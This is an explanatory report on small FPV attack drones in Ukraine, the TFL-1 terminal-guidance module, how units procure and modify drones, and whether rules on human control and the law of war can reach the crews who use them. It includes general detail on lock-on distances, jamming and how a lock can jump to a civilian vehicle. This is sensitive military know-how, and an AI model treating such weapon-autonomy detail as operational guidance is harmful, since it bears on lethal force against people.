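# Autonomous drones in small military units, and whether rules on human control can be enforced

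## Background: small drones, small units and the rules on human control

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft, usually with four rotors, that a pilot flies using goggles that show live video from its camera. Most carry an explosive and blow up with it. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reports that Russian and Ukrainian forces both began flying them in combat in late 2022. By 2025 the Ukrainian armed forces were using more than 200,000 drones a month, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre.

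Radio jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone just before the strike. Manufacturers have responded with software that steers the drone through the last few hundred metres to a target the pilot has marked, and some are working on drones that look for targets themselves. The debate over how much of an attack a machine may carry out, and what a person must decide, began with missiles and torpedoes and now extends to these drones, which cost a few hundred dollars. The United States has had a written policy on this question since 2012, and governments have discussed it at United Nations talks in Geneva since 2014. They had in mind weapons developed through long government programmes, but FPV drones belong to crews of a few soldiers, whose units often choose, buy and modify them. A rule on human control therefore has to reach those units to have any effect.

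### The crew and its radio link

The Kyiv Independent's *‘He’s mine’* follows a four-person crew through a day in December 2024, in a dugout near Kupiansk in eastern Ukraine, less than two kilometres from Russian positions. The crew's commander was also the navigator and worked out where the targets were. The pilot sat beside him in goggles. A third soldier, in the next dugout, tied a fragmentation charge to each drone and wired it to explode on impact. A separate reconnaissance team spotted six Russian infantrymen in a tree line and reported them to the crew. The flight took about four minutes. The first drone hit a soldier but failed to explode, and the crew had another in the air within two minutes. There were more than 150 drones on the shelves, at $300 to $500 each, roughly a tenth of the price of a Western artillery shell. Crews for longer-range strike drones are similar. Euromaidan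 Press' *Two targets and ammo with one drone* lists a pilot, a navigator, a technician and a sapper, the soldier who handles explosives.

This arrangement depends on two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. An FPV drone lacks the built-in stabilisation of a commercial camera drone, so the pilot makes small corrections all the way down. A drone that loses its link near the target will probably miss.

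The link is also weakest on the final approach. A jammer drowns the pilot's signal in noise at the drone's antenna, and by then the pilot's transmitter may be several kilometres behind the drone, while the jammer is a few hundred metres ahead. Russian troops put portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, according to Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers interviewed for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS. Hills and buildings also block the signal as the drone drops towards the ground.

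OSW's *Game of drones* (2025), a study by a Warsaw research centre, cites estimates that jamming stopped up to 75% of all drones on both sides in 2024. Pilots told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even very skilled pilots succeed only 30 to 50% of the time. CSIS puts the success rate at around 70 to 80% when software handles the approach. Those figures rest largely on interviews, some with companies that sell the software, so we can be more confident that the software helps than about how much it helps.

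Crews have other ways to get around jamming. They change frequency, and Molloy describes a move from two main bands in 2023 to a range of 300 to 1,200 megahertz. They can also use a fibre-optic drone, which unreels a thin cable behind it and needs no radio. Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight to a target already chosen. Of these remedies, it matters most for rules on human control because it takes a task away from the pilot.

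### From squad to brigade

Armies group small units into larger ones, and every case below uses the names of these units. The table's Ukrainian figures come from Thomas's *How Ukraine’s Military Chain of Command Works*, and its US Army figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

| Unit | Soldiers, Ukraine | Soldiers, United States | Usual leader |
|---|---|---|---|
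| Squad | 8–12 | 4–12 | Sergeant |
| Platoon | 15–45 | 16–50 | Lieutenant |
| Company | 80–200 | 60–200 | Captain |
| Battalion | 200–1,000 | 400–1,000 | Major or lieutenant colonel |
| Brigade | 2,500 to over 5,000 | 4,000–4,700 | Colonel or brigadier general |

FPV drone crews in Ukraine are smaller than a squad. They usually belong to a drone company or battalion, which commands them and answers to a brigade. The 3rd Assault Brigade, for example, has a drone battalion of 251 to 500 people, including strike crews and a reconnaissance company, according to MilitaryLand's *Unmanned Systems Battalion*.

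A unit's label can change quickly, though. The Kupiansk crew's unit, Achilles, is now a brigade. It started as an improvised reconnaissance group in May 2022 and became a company in February 2023, a battalion about a year later and a regiment in January 2025. When it became a regiment, it had an authorised strength of over three thousand but just over five hundred soldiers, its commander said in ArmyInform's *Achilles Brigade creates UGV and EW units around 3000 vacancies announced* (2026).

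Drones are bought at a higher level than the small units that fly them. The Ukrainian state orders drones centrally and delivered more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, according to the defence minister. Since June 2025, brigades in key sectors have also ordered FPV drones directly from selected manufacturers through a state website, according to OSW. President Volodymyr Zelensky has said that every combat battalion now also receives 7 to 8 million hryvnias a month for drones, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy*. At 2025 exchange rates, that would buy between 330 and 640 drones of the kind the Kupiansk crew flew. Volunteers also supply drones, in a less orderly way. Early in the war they raised money for particular units and assembled drones in home workshops. OSW counts more than 250 models in service with Ukraine's drone forces alone.

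### The steps of an attack

*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) treats an attack as a sequence of actions, which soldiers call a kill chain. An attack by a small drone can be described in five steps: find a possible target, identify it, choose to attack it, steer the weapon to it and strike. Three ways of operating a drone divide these steps differently between people and software.

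| Step | Remote control | Terminal guidance | Area search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew or reconnaissance team | Crew or reconnaissance team | Weapon, inside an area a person has set |
| Identify | Person | Person, sometimes with prompts from software | Weapon, by matching a set type of target |
| Choose | Person | Person, at lock-on | Weapon |
| Steer | Pilot | Pilot until lock-on, then software | Weapon |
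| Strike | Pilot | Software | Weapon |

Lock-on is the moment when the pilot marks a target on the screen and the software begins to track it. CSIS describes the procedure for the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system. The pilot enters a PIN code before the mission, flies to the area by hand, looks for a target in an enlarged part of the picture, confirms it by eye and activates the lock-on. The drone then descends without further input. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the drone's course slightly, perhaps towards thinner armour.

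Some products also help identify objects. CSIS describes software that recognises infantry, civilian cars, trucks and tanks and locks on from a kilometre away. This is still terminal guidance if the pilot picks which object to attack, but the pilot may be approving the software's suggestion about something barely visible on a poor video feed.

In area search, nobody picks the particular target. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, which flies over a wide area looking for enemy radars and dives into any that matches its programmed description. The American military developed a comparable weapon called LOCAAS, which could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. The tests were successful, but the military never fielded it because, according to Work, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high.

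It may not be possible to tell from the hardware which kind of weapon a system is. Scharre, in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, points out that the Harpy's seeker may work just like the one on an ordinary radar-homing missile. The two weapons differ in how long and how widely they search, and in whether the person launching them has a particular radar in mind. A drone can also change category in flight. Annett, Bitterman and Giordano (2026), in *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, note that a single system may combine remote control, automatic functions and autonomous decisions, and they want military documents to specify which subsystem does what. This is sound advice for a drone with terminal guidance, which is autonomous only in the last seconds of its flight.

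### What the rules ask of people

States have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, as Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains, and CSIS found no definition in Ukrainian law or policy. The most detailed definitions are in the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which binds the US armed forces. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

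The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a group of targets. The directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group, but not a particular model of tank. So a drone that follows a truck its pilot has locked on to is semi-autonomous. A drone ordered to attack any tank within a given square on the map is autonomous, but the directive does not prohibit it either.

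It requires instead that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Work stresses that this does not require anyone to supervise the weapon throughout the attack. A person can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to launch.

Many states and campaigners prefer the broader standard of meaningful human control, but they disagree about what it requires. Some want a person to be able to intervene and shut the weapon down at any step. Scharre, who helped shape the Pentagon's policy, objects that a standard this strict would rule out homing missiles and torpedoes that nearly every military has used for decades without protest. His objection is strong against the strict version, but it leaves open a looser one, in which a person must choose each target but need not steer the weapon to it.

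The law of war applies whichever phrase a government favours. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) places three duties on an attacker. Distinction requires the attacker to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the likely civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. Precautions require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive.

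A pilot with a working link can check the target and break off the attack almost until impact, but nobody can do so once the drone has locked on and the link is jammed. One soldier told Molloy that an approaching drone flew at 60 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the last 300 metres take 18 seconds and a full kilometre takes a minute. If a civilian steps into view during that time, the pilot cannot call off the attack. The period without a human check is much longer when a drone searches an area for targets, because whoever launches it has to judge in advance everything it might meet during its flight.

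### Three decisions

Someone decides to acquire an autonomous function, someone may alter it, and someone switches it on in an attack. These can be different people, far apart. For example, a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, demonstrated a guidance module to CSIS that consists of a camera and a small computer board, costs around $50 to $100, and fits between the rails that hold an FPV drone's front camera. If a brigade ordered a few hundred of these modules, its commander would be deciding to acquire terminal guidance. A technician in the brigade's workshop who later loaded different software onto the boards would be altering the weapon, and a pilot who saw a truck and flipped the switch that hands over the steering would be switching the function on.

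Older rules assumed that militaries would acquire and modify weapons far from the front. The American directive, with some exemptions, requires senior Pentagon officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It makes the heads of the military departments responsible for legal review of purchases and modifications, and treats operators mainly as trained users of a finished product. It also tells the commanders of whole theatres of war to ensure that nobody in the field modifies a weapon to give it an unapproved kind of autonomy, but these four-star commanders are far removed from brigade workshops. The parts are now cheap, Ukrainian developers build on open-source software, and CSIS reports that soldiers learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

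The phrase "squad level" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean only that a squad uses an autonomous function on a drone supplied from above with the software already installed, or it may mean that the squad buys or builds the function itself. The Kupiansk crew attached its own explosives and chose how to fly each attack, but it took its drones from a stock that a larger organisation had filled. A rule about when to press the switch would have to reach the crew through training and orders, while a rule about what the switch does would have to reach whoever bought the drone or last changed its software.

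## A guidance module for cheap drones: the TFL-1

The Fourth Law, the Kyiv company that demonstrated its terminal guidance module to CSIS, sells the module as the TFL-1. Yaroslav Azhnyuk founded the company in 2023, after running a business that made cameras for watching pets. He also founded Odd Systems, which makes thermal cameras for drones, and announced a merger of the two companies in December 2026.

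### How the module spread

Pilots of Ukraine's 58th Brigade began flying drones with the TFL-1 in March 2025, according to their commander, Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, in dev.ua's *Yaroslav Azhnyuk's startup The Fourth Law announced the first round of funding*. The Fourth Law made the module public that July. Some early customers were front-line units that bought small batches to try out. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* cites a Le Monde report on one such unit, which was sceptical but ordered some after a demonstration and later ordered 30 more. The 412th Nemesis Brigade bought 100, for no more than $10,000 at $50 to $100 a module. That is a small order, since OSW estimates that a brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month.

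In September 2025, Vyriy, one of Ukraine's largest FPV manufacturers, began serial production of its Vyriy-10 drone with the TFL-1 already installed. It announced that it would sell the drone for $448, as Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*. This changed who decides to acquire the autonomy. The Nemesis brigade bought 100 separate modules because someone there wanted terminal guidance, but a crew that receives the new Vyriy-10 gets it even if nobody in its brigade asked for it.

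Other manufacturers followed. Ukrainian Armor won state approval in April 2026 for a version of its UB60D drone with the module (Smith, 2026, *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*). TAF Industries, another of the country's biggest FPV producers, did the same with its Kolibri 10 Advance in July. This approval, which Ukrainians call codification, clears a weapon for the armed forces to use and for the state to buy (24 Канал, 2026, *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку*). Units can also order the Kolibri themselves on a state marketplace.

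According to Velhan, about 20 brigades were using the TFL-1 in November 2025. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) reports that more than 70 military units were using the company's guidance systems by December 2026. These counts are hard to compare because "unit" may mean a battalion as well as a brigade, and a unit testing 30 modules counts the same as one that puts them on every drone.

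DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, cites Ukrainian reporting that factories were fitting TFL modules to tens of thousands of drones a month by July 2026. Ukraine was already using more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, so the modules' share is substantial but probably well under half. Militarnyi gives a much larger figure, hundreds of thousands of drones from over 200 manufacturers, but that total includes drones that carry only one of the two companies' cameras.

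Even by the lower figure, terminal guidance has grown quickly. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in March that Ukraine had bought roughly 10,000 drones with this kind of guidance, about 0.5% of its purchases, and that the military hoped to raise that share to at least half during 2025. In September 2025, Azhnyuk predicted that most drones at the front would have such systems within six to nine months. Many other companies also make them, so we can't tell from The Fourth Law's output alone whether he was right.

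### One strike from take-off to impact

A mission with the TFL-1 starts like any other FPV flight, with the pilot steering by hand. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's weapons industry, if jamming breaks the link on the way, the module can switch to a cruise mode that keeps the drone on its existing path until the pilot regains control. At this stage, no target has been marked.

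The pilot then finds the target in the video and decides whether to attack it. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration that its reporter watched at a test site outside Kyiv. The drone carried no explosive, and the target was a dilapidated car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. The pilot selected the car, and a red flash on his monitor showed that the software had locked on. He let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car.

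In most accounts of combat use, the pilot locks on from 400 to 500 metres away. The Kolibri, the newer drone, allows lock-on from up to a kilometre.

After lock-on, the pilot can still move the aim point or correct the attack for as long as the link lasts, 24 Канал reports. That presumably includes steering the drone away, but the drone is now on its final approach, where the link is weakest.

When the link fails, the software keeps steering the drone without the crew. It searches each new camera image for the target, estimates where the target has moved and adjusts the drone's course until the drone hits something. If the video has also failed, the crew may learn the result only from a reconnaissance drone overhead.

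### How a lock can fail

The software has to recognise the target the pilot marked repeatedly as the drone flies. Simple systems do this by following a patch of pixels, and the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the technique to the focus tracking on an ordinary camera. Such a system can lose a truck that drives into shadow, because the patch suddenly looks different. It can also lose a soldier or vehicle if trees hide them for long enough.

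Azhnyuk told the newspaper that his company's main improvement is software that recognises a type of object as well as a pattern of pixels, so it can keep tracking a vehicle that passes through shadow or along a treeline. The company trained it on hours of combat footage, according to NPR, and it can recognise vehicles, light armour, tanks and flying objects. An engineer in Nemesis said that recognising soldiers on foot reliably is extremely difficult without better optics than cheap drones carry.

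Soldiers who had tried AI targeting by mid-2025 reported more problems. A pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade called it "raw, unfinished tech" in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, and said it struggled with moving targets such as a vehicle on rough ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, said trees confused the software and it could mistake a puddle with a metallic shine for a vehicle. In one operation, his team switched it on only after a first drone had hit the target. He found it most useful when a target was already burning and easy to see. Neither man named the TFL-1, and they may have been using other products, so their complaints are better evidence about AI targeting in 2025 than about this module in late 2026.

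Most of these failures end in a miss. The drone loses the truck, flies into a tree or hits the ground, and the crew has wasted a few hundred dollars. A lock that jumps to another object is more dangerous. Suppose the pilot marks a military truck, which passes behind a building just as a farmer's truck comes out on the other side. Software that matches targets by approximate size and position may lock onto the farmer's truck. The drone would then hit something nobody had chosen, and the pilot couldn't correct it if the link was down. There seems to be no public data on how often this happens with the TFL-1.

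Better recognition reduces this risk but cannot remove it, because software that can identify a truck still cannot determine whose it is. Kateryna Bondar, the author of the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that software trained on footage from Ukraine's cheap cameras can distinguish a tank from a person, but that nobody has solved how to distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. The pilot has to make that distinction before lock-on. If the lock later moves from a soldier to a civilian running beside him, the software cannot detect the error.

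### Who measured the hits

The best-known result comes from one brigade. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that the brigade's drones had hit their targets 20% of the time before they carried his company's products and 80% afterwards. The newspaper described the figures as preliminary. The company usually makes the broader claim that the TFL-1 makes missions two to four times as successful. 24 Канал notes that the makers gave this estimate without explaining how they had tested it, and DroneXL warns that it is not independent data. No one appears to have published an independent measurement of the TFL-1's hit rate.

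Soldiers have reported their own results, but the samples are tiny. The front-line unit in Velhan's account hit with all of its first 10 launches, including some at targets where the radio signal did not reach. A pilot in Nemesis said that about half of his brigade's first 20 strikes succeeded. Drones that hit only three times in four would still hit 10 out of 10 in about one of every 18 sets of 10 launches. Ten hits out of 20 would be unsurprising for any true rate between about 30% and 70%. The gap is too wide to attribute confidently to luck, so the two units probably differed in their targets, their pilots, the jamming they faced or what they counted as a success.

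That last difference can be large. Suppose a crew launches 100 drones and loses 30 to early jamming, technical faults or enemy fire before the pilot can lock on. If 80% of the remaining 70 hit, the crew can truthfully report a success rate of 80% after lock-on, but only 56 of its 100 drones have hit anything. A drone may also hit without doing damage, as the Kupiansk crew's first drone did when its charge failed to explode. Reports on the TFL-1 rarely state which of these measures they use.

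The gain also depends on how often a crew hit its targets before using the module. A fourfold gain is possible only for a crew that used to hit 25% of the time or less. CSIS found that the most skilled pilots succeed in 30 to 50% of missions without guidance. The module could at most roughly triple the success rate of a pilot at the bottom of that range, and double it for one at the top. The largest gains should therefore go to ordinary crews under heavy jamming. If the company's first customers were such crews, its results would be real but would not apply to every crew.

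A fair test would be simple to design. The same crews would fly drones with and without the module, in random order and against similar targets, and count every launch. The Ukrainian military may have run such a test, but it does not appear to have published the results.

Sales are indirect evidence that the module works, because Ukrainian units have dropped guidance systems that disappointed them. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs a competing company, told Euromaidan Press that interest in AI-guided drones rose in March 2024 and collapsed by June, after a company sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training and soldiers saw that they did not work. The TFL-1 has kept spreading for more than a year and a half, and at least one unit reordered after its first trial. These sales suggest the module is useful, but they don't show much about whether the gain is nearer to two or to four, particularly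 as soldiers earn extra points, which they can exchange for equipment, for strikes with these guided drones.

A doubling seems plausible for an average crew whose drones are often jammed near the target. Some units probably achieve a fourfold gain, but the public evidence is too limited to treat that as typical.

### What a hit costs

These claims can be quantified using the price of the Vyriy-10, which was $448 with the module in September 2025. Azhnyuk said the module added 10% to the cost, which implies a price of about $407 without it. The table is based on an assumed hit rate of 20% for crews without the module, as in the brigade Azhnyuk described.

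| | Price per drone | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the module | $407 | 20% | 5 | $2,035 |
| With the module, twofold gain | $448 | 40% | 2.5 | $1,120 |
| With the module, fourfold gain | $448 | 80% | 1.25 | $560 |

The cost per hit falls by 45% if the module doubles the hit rate and by more than 70% if the module quadruples it. These percentages are the same whatever the crew's original hit rate. The crew also needs fewer missions per hit, so it spends less time flying from a position that the enemy may find.

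The 10% figure may be too low. The company has also given a range of 10 to 20%, and a module that costs $50 to $100 would add 12 to 25% to the price of a $407 drone. But this hardly changes the calculation. If the hit rate starts at 20%, it has to reach 22% for the module to pay for itself at a 10% price increase, and 25% at a 25% increase.

A brigade commander can therefore sensibly buy the module without knowing how well it works. It would be worth the price even if it performed far below the company's claims, so commanders have little reason to wait for an independent test. But this calculation leaves out the harm done if a drone hits the wrong target. A strike on the farmer's truck would cost the brigade $448, the same as a miss, and might be recorded as a hit if nobody checked closely.

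### The seconds between lock-on and impact

How long the drone flies after lock-on depends on its speed and its distance from the target. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives a top speed of 80 kilometres an hour for The Fourth Law's own drone, the Lupynis-10. The soldier who spoke to Molloy estimated the speed of an approaching drone at 60 kilometres an hour. At those speeds, the drone would reach a stationary target in the following times.

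| Distance at lock-on | At 80 km/h | At 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 400 metres | 18 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 500 metres | 22 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 1,000 metres | 45 seconds | 60 seconds |

The scene can change in eighteen seconds. Someone walking at a normal pace covers about 25 metres in that time, enough to leave a house and reach a vehicle parked in the street. A soldier could drop his weapon and raise his hands, or passengers could get out of a car and turn out to be a family.

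The pilot could act on any of this only while the radio link works. If the link fails 200 metres from the target, he has to notice the change, understand it and steer the drone away before the last nine seconds of the flight. The video and command signals can also fail separately. If only the command signal fails, he can see a child step into the road but can't steer the drone away. A reconnaissance team with its own drone might see the child too, but it could only tell the pilot, who can no longer control the drone.

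These times are longer if the target is moving away. If a car is driving at 50 kilometres an hour and the drone follows at 80, the drone gains on it at only 30. Starting 500 metres behind, the drone needs a minute to catch up, and by then the car has travelled more than 800 metres. A pilot who locked on to the car on an empty road could hit it outside a shop in the next village, so he would have to judge the road ahead as well as the car before locking on.

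### What the pilot can no longer stop

The pilot chooses the target. He sees it on video shortly before the strike, which an artillery crew usually cannot do, and the software attacks nothing until he has marked a target. Staff at The Fourth Law stress this point, and CSIS likewise found that Ukraine's AI-enabled systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. After lock-on, however, the pilot can no longer be sure that he can call off the strike.

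One reply is that armies have always used weapons they cannot call back, such as artillery shells, which may fly for more than 20 seconds after leaving the gun. An unguided drone is not fully under control either, because a pilot who loses the link cannot call off the attack. There is also a humanitarian argument for the module, since a jammed drone without guidance may come down with its explosive somewhere nobody intended.

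This reply is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves out what happens after the link fails. A manually flown FPV drone usually falls then, as DroneXL notes, so losing contact tends to end the attack. With the TFL-1, the attack goes ahead. The module makes a correct decision to attack more effective, but if the pilot has made a mistake or a civilian has appeared, jamming no longer offers a good chance that the drone will miss.

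Some weapons let an operator abort an attack. The American company AeroVironment's *2025 Product Catalog* (2026) lists a "wave-off feature & recommit capability" on a portable anti-armour drone, which lets an operator wave the weapon off a target and then send it back in. Buyers can therefore ask for a way to abort, but the operator's order still has to reach the weapon by radio. To preserve the pilot's veto under jamming, a manufacturer would have to make the drone break off its attack automatically whenever the link failed. Russian jammers could then stop it as easily as they stop an ordinary drone, and few units would have a reason to buy the module.

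A rule that requires a person to be able to abort until impact would therefore rule out the TFL-1 in the conditions for which Ukrainian units buy it. A more realistic rule would apply at lock-on. It could require pilots to mark only targets they have positively identified, check where a moving target is heading, and hold off if civilians or similar vehicles are close enough for the lock to jump to them. The law of war already supports this approach, because an attacker who cannot call off a strike later must check more carefully beforehand. But such a rule depends on pilots following it in a dugout, with poor video, when the target may be about to disappear.

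The state could also limit the distance at which the software allows a lock. Halving that distance would halve the time the drone flies without a human check, and the limit wouldn't depend on each pilot's judgment. A handful of companies could build it into tens of thousands of drones a month, and the ministry could make it a condition of codification. The ministry would have to check later versions too, because users can install new software on the TFL-1 within minutes, according to Litnarovych, and the company's published plans include drones that search for targets themselves. The distance is growing. Accounts from 2025 mostly put the autonomous part of the flight at 400 to 500 metres, while the Kolibri's makers advertised up to a kilometre in July 2026. At 80 kilometres an hour, that means a pilot could wait about 45 seconds after locking on, up from about 20.

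## Workshops and a drone market inside Ukraine's brigades

Ukraine has no single programme for autonomous drones. Crews get them through central contracts, from two linked state marketplaces, from volunteers, and through deals between their unit and a manufacturer. Some drones reach the front without codification, so if the ministry made a shorter lock-on distance a condition of codification, the limit would apply only to the drones that need it.

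### Who buys and who approves

Most drones still come through central contracts. The Defence Procurement Agency, the ministry's purchasing arm, buys them from manufacturers for the armed forces. *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (Zadorozhnyy, 2025) reports that the agency supplied 2.4 million of the roughly 3 million FPV drones the military expected to receive in 2025, mostly under direct contracts.

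Since July 2025, units have also been able to choose drones on a state website called DOT-Chain Defence. The Defence Procurement Agency's *One billion UAH for the purchase of FPV drones* (2025) describes the procedure. A unit selects products within its budget, the agency pays, and the manufacturer delivers to the unit. Manufacturers apply to the agency to join, so the agency oversees the catalogue. The site opened to 10 brigades with a billion hryvnias to spend. By November 2026, units had received more than 1.5 million drones and other items through the site, which listed over 1,800 products from 300 manufacturers, according to h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026).

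The other marketplace, Brave1 Market, lets units pay with points. It belongs to Brave1, a state body that gives weapons developers grants and connects them with the military. A unit submits video of a strike, and Brave1 checks it and awards the points, according to Forces News' *Inside military marketplace helping Ukraine replenish its frontline more quickly*. Killing a Russian soldier earns about six points and hitting a mobile rocket launcher up to 50, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency*. Units also earn points for reconnaissance, supply runs and evacuating the wounded. The unit then picks the equipment, and the state pays through DOT-Chain. More than 400 units ordered about $1 billion worth of equipment in the first year, from August 2025, according to the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders in the first year*.

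Units also have their own budgets. Pavlo Palisa, deputy head of the president's office, writes in Ukrinform's *How decentralized procurement in AFU changing war game* that since December 2024 each brigade has received 27 million hryvnias a month for drones and similar equipment. Regiments get 14 to 16 million and separate battalions 5 to 6 million. At 2025 exchange rates, a brigade's monthly allocation would buy about 1,450 Vyriy-10 drones with the TFL-1 installed.

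These budgets give units the most freedom. When Brave1 Market opened in 2025, Brave1 announced that units could use their own funds to buy products the state had not codified, by direct agreement with the manufacturer. Since August 2026, units can also write their own specifications, including the type of radio link, the cameras and the payload. InternetUA's *Brave1 Market дозволив військовим замовляти дрони "під себе"* (2026) reports that the site sends the request to manufacturers and hides their names from the unit. If several offers match on every technical point, the cheapest wins, and the unit signs the contract itself. Uncodified FPV drones are also eligible.

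Volunteers still help supply drones. The Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, has paid for drones that shoot down other drones, at under $2,000 each. About 400,000 of the FPV drones in the minister's figures for 2025 were in addition to the agency's 2.4 million and the 200,000 it delivered through DOT-Chain. Units probably bought many of these themselves or received them as donations. A donated drone doesn't need a state contract, so the donor and the unit may be the only people who consider what software it carries.

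| Route | Who chooses the drone | Who pays | Central check on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central contract | Ministry and its agency | State | Codification |
| DOT-Chain Defence | Unit | State | Agency oversees the catalogue |
| Brave1 points | Unit | State | State decides what points can buy |
| Unit's own budget | Unit | Unit | Codification not required |
| Donation | Donor and unit | Donor | Possibly none |

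### Workshops and soldier-programmers

After a drone reaches the brigade, a workshop can still add functions that were not part of the original order. CSIS found that technicians can turn the same FPV frame into an attack drone, a bomber, a reconnaissance drone or a radio relay by changing what they attach to it. In 2026 the ministry began letting units spend points on separate cameras, controllers, navigation modules and software, according to Particle News' *Ukraine Expands Brave1 e‑Points Market to Let Units Buy Components*.

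Some of the people who write the software serve in the forces or work for them. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes two developers for Ukraine's National Guard: "Walrus", a mathematician and AI instructor who now develops drones, and "Jack", who programs AI for them. Jack described the current state as "task-level autonomy", in which software takes over single jobs such as tracking a target or steering the final approach. Neither mentioned needing outside approval before a crew uses their software, though such a requirement may exist.

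People outside the military write targeting software too. In December 2025, *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2025) reported that a Ukrainian hobbyist with no team or budget had built two working AI models that recognise targets in FPV footage. The hobbyist warned about the ethics of using such models in war and in peacetime. A model that recognises a tank in footage is still far from a weapon. Walrus expects the hardest part to be the full control system, which has to process the video, track the drone's position and steer. But a brigade with one capable programmer could start on the recognition part by itself.

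Technicians have less freedom with commercial modules. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies encrypt their software so that Russia cannot copy it from captured drones. The encryption probably also stops brigade workshops from rewriting the software. A technician can install the company's version or replace the software altogether, but can't easily change how it follows a target.

Feedback from the front travels quickly. Soldiers can rate products on DOT-Chain, and the agency planned to connect it to an army phone app that sends requests for repairs and support straight to the manufacturer. Mukhina (2026) reports in *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine’s unique 1,800-item weapons store?* that products in stock arrive in about eight days and pre-orders in about six weeks. New software needs no delivery. The software still needs a lot of improvement. An officer in the Unmanned Systems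 Forces, the drone branch of Ukraine's military, told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. Somebody would have to check each new version of the software.

### What a review would have to handle

The often-quoted figure of 4.5 million FPV drones for 2025 was a purchase plan that the ministry announced that March, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine to buy 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025). The military received about two-thirds of that number. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) estimates 2026 production at 8 to 9 million. That is plausible, because the procurement agency's drone deliveries by October were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025, according to Powers's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). The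 industry has also grown. OSW's yearly figures add up to 463 new aerospace companies between the start of 2022 and April 2025. More than 160 companies make FPV drones, according to *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026) by Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council.

The military also counts the targets its drones hit. The President of Ukraine put the total at nearly 820,000 for 2025, and Ukrinform's *Сили оборони цьогоріч уразили дронами понад 2 мільйони ворожих цілей* (2026) put it at more than 257,000 for October 2026 alone. The table divides these totals evenly among 200 brigades, roughly the number that had ordered through DOT-Chain by late 2025.

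| | Per day, whole force | Per day, average brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Drones of all types used, 2025 | 6,600 | 33 |
| FPV drones received, 2025 | 8,200 | 41 |
| FPV drones produced, 2026 | 22,000–25,000 | 110–123 |
| Drone hits, 2025 | 2,200 | 11 |
| Drone hits, October 2026 | 8,300 | 41 |

Drone use varies widely around these averages. A brigade in a quiet sector uses far fewer drones than one under attack, and some of the total goes to separate regiments and battalions.

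If an officer outside the crew had to approve every launch, approving 120 launches a day at five minutes each would take ten hours, which two officers could share. The delay would be a bigger problem than the workload. The Kupiansk crew had a second drone in the air within two minutes of the first one's failure, and a soldier in a tree line may not stay there for five minutes.

Reviewing hits afterwards is more practical. If each of October's 8,300 daily hits took ten minutes to review, about 170 people working eight-hour shifts could cover them all. Ukraine already does something similar. The ministry says Brave1's specialists have verified all of the more than 2 million hits it has counted in 2026. But they check the video to give units the right number of points. A unit has no reason to submit video of a strike on the farmer's truck, and a drone that vanished earns nothing. A legal review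 would need footage from every flight in which the software took over, including those that earned no points.

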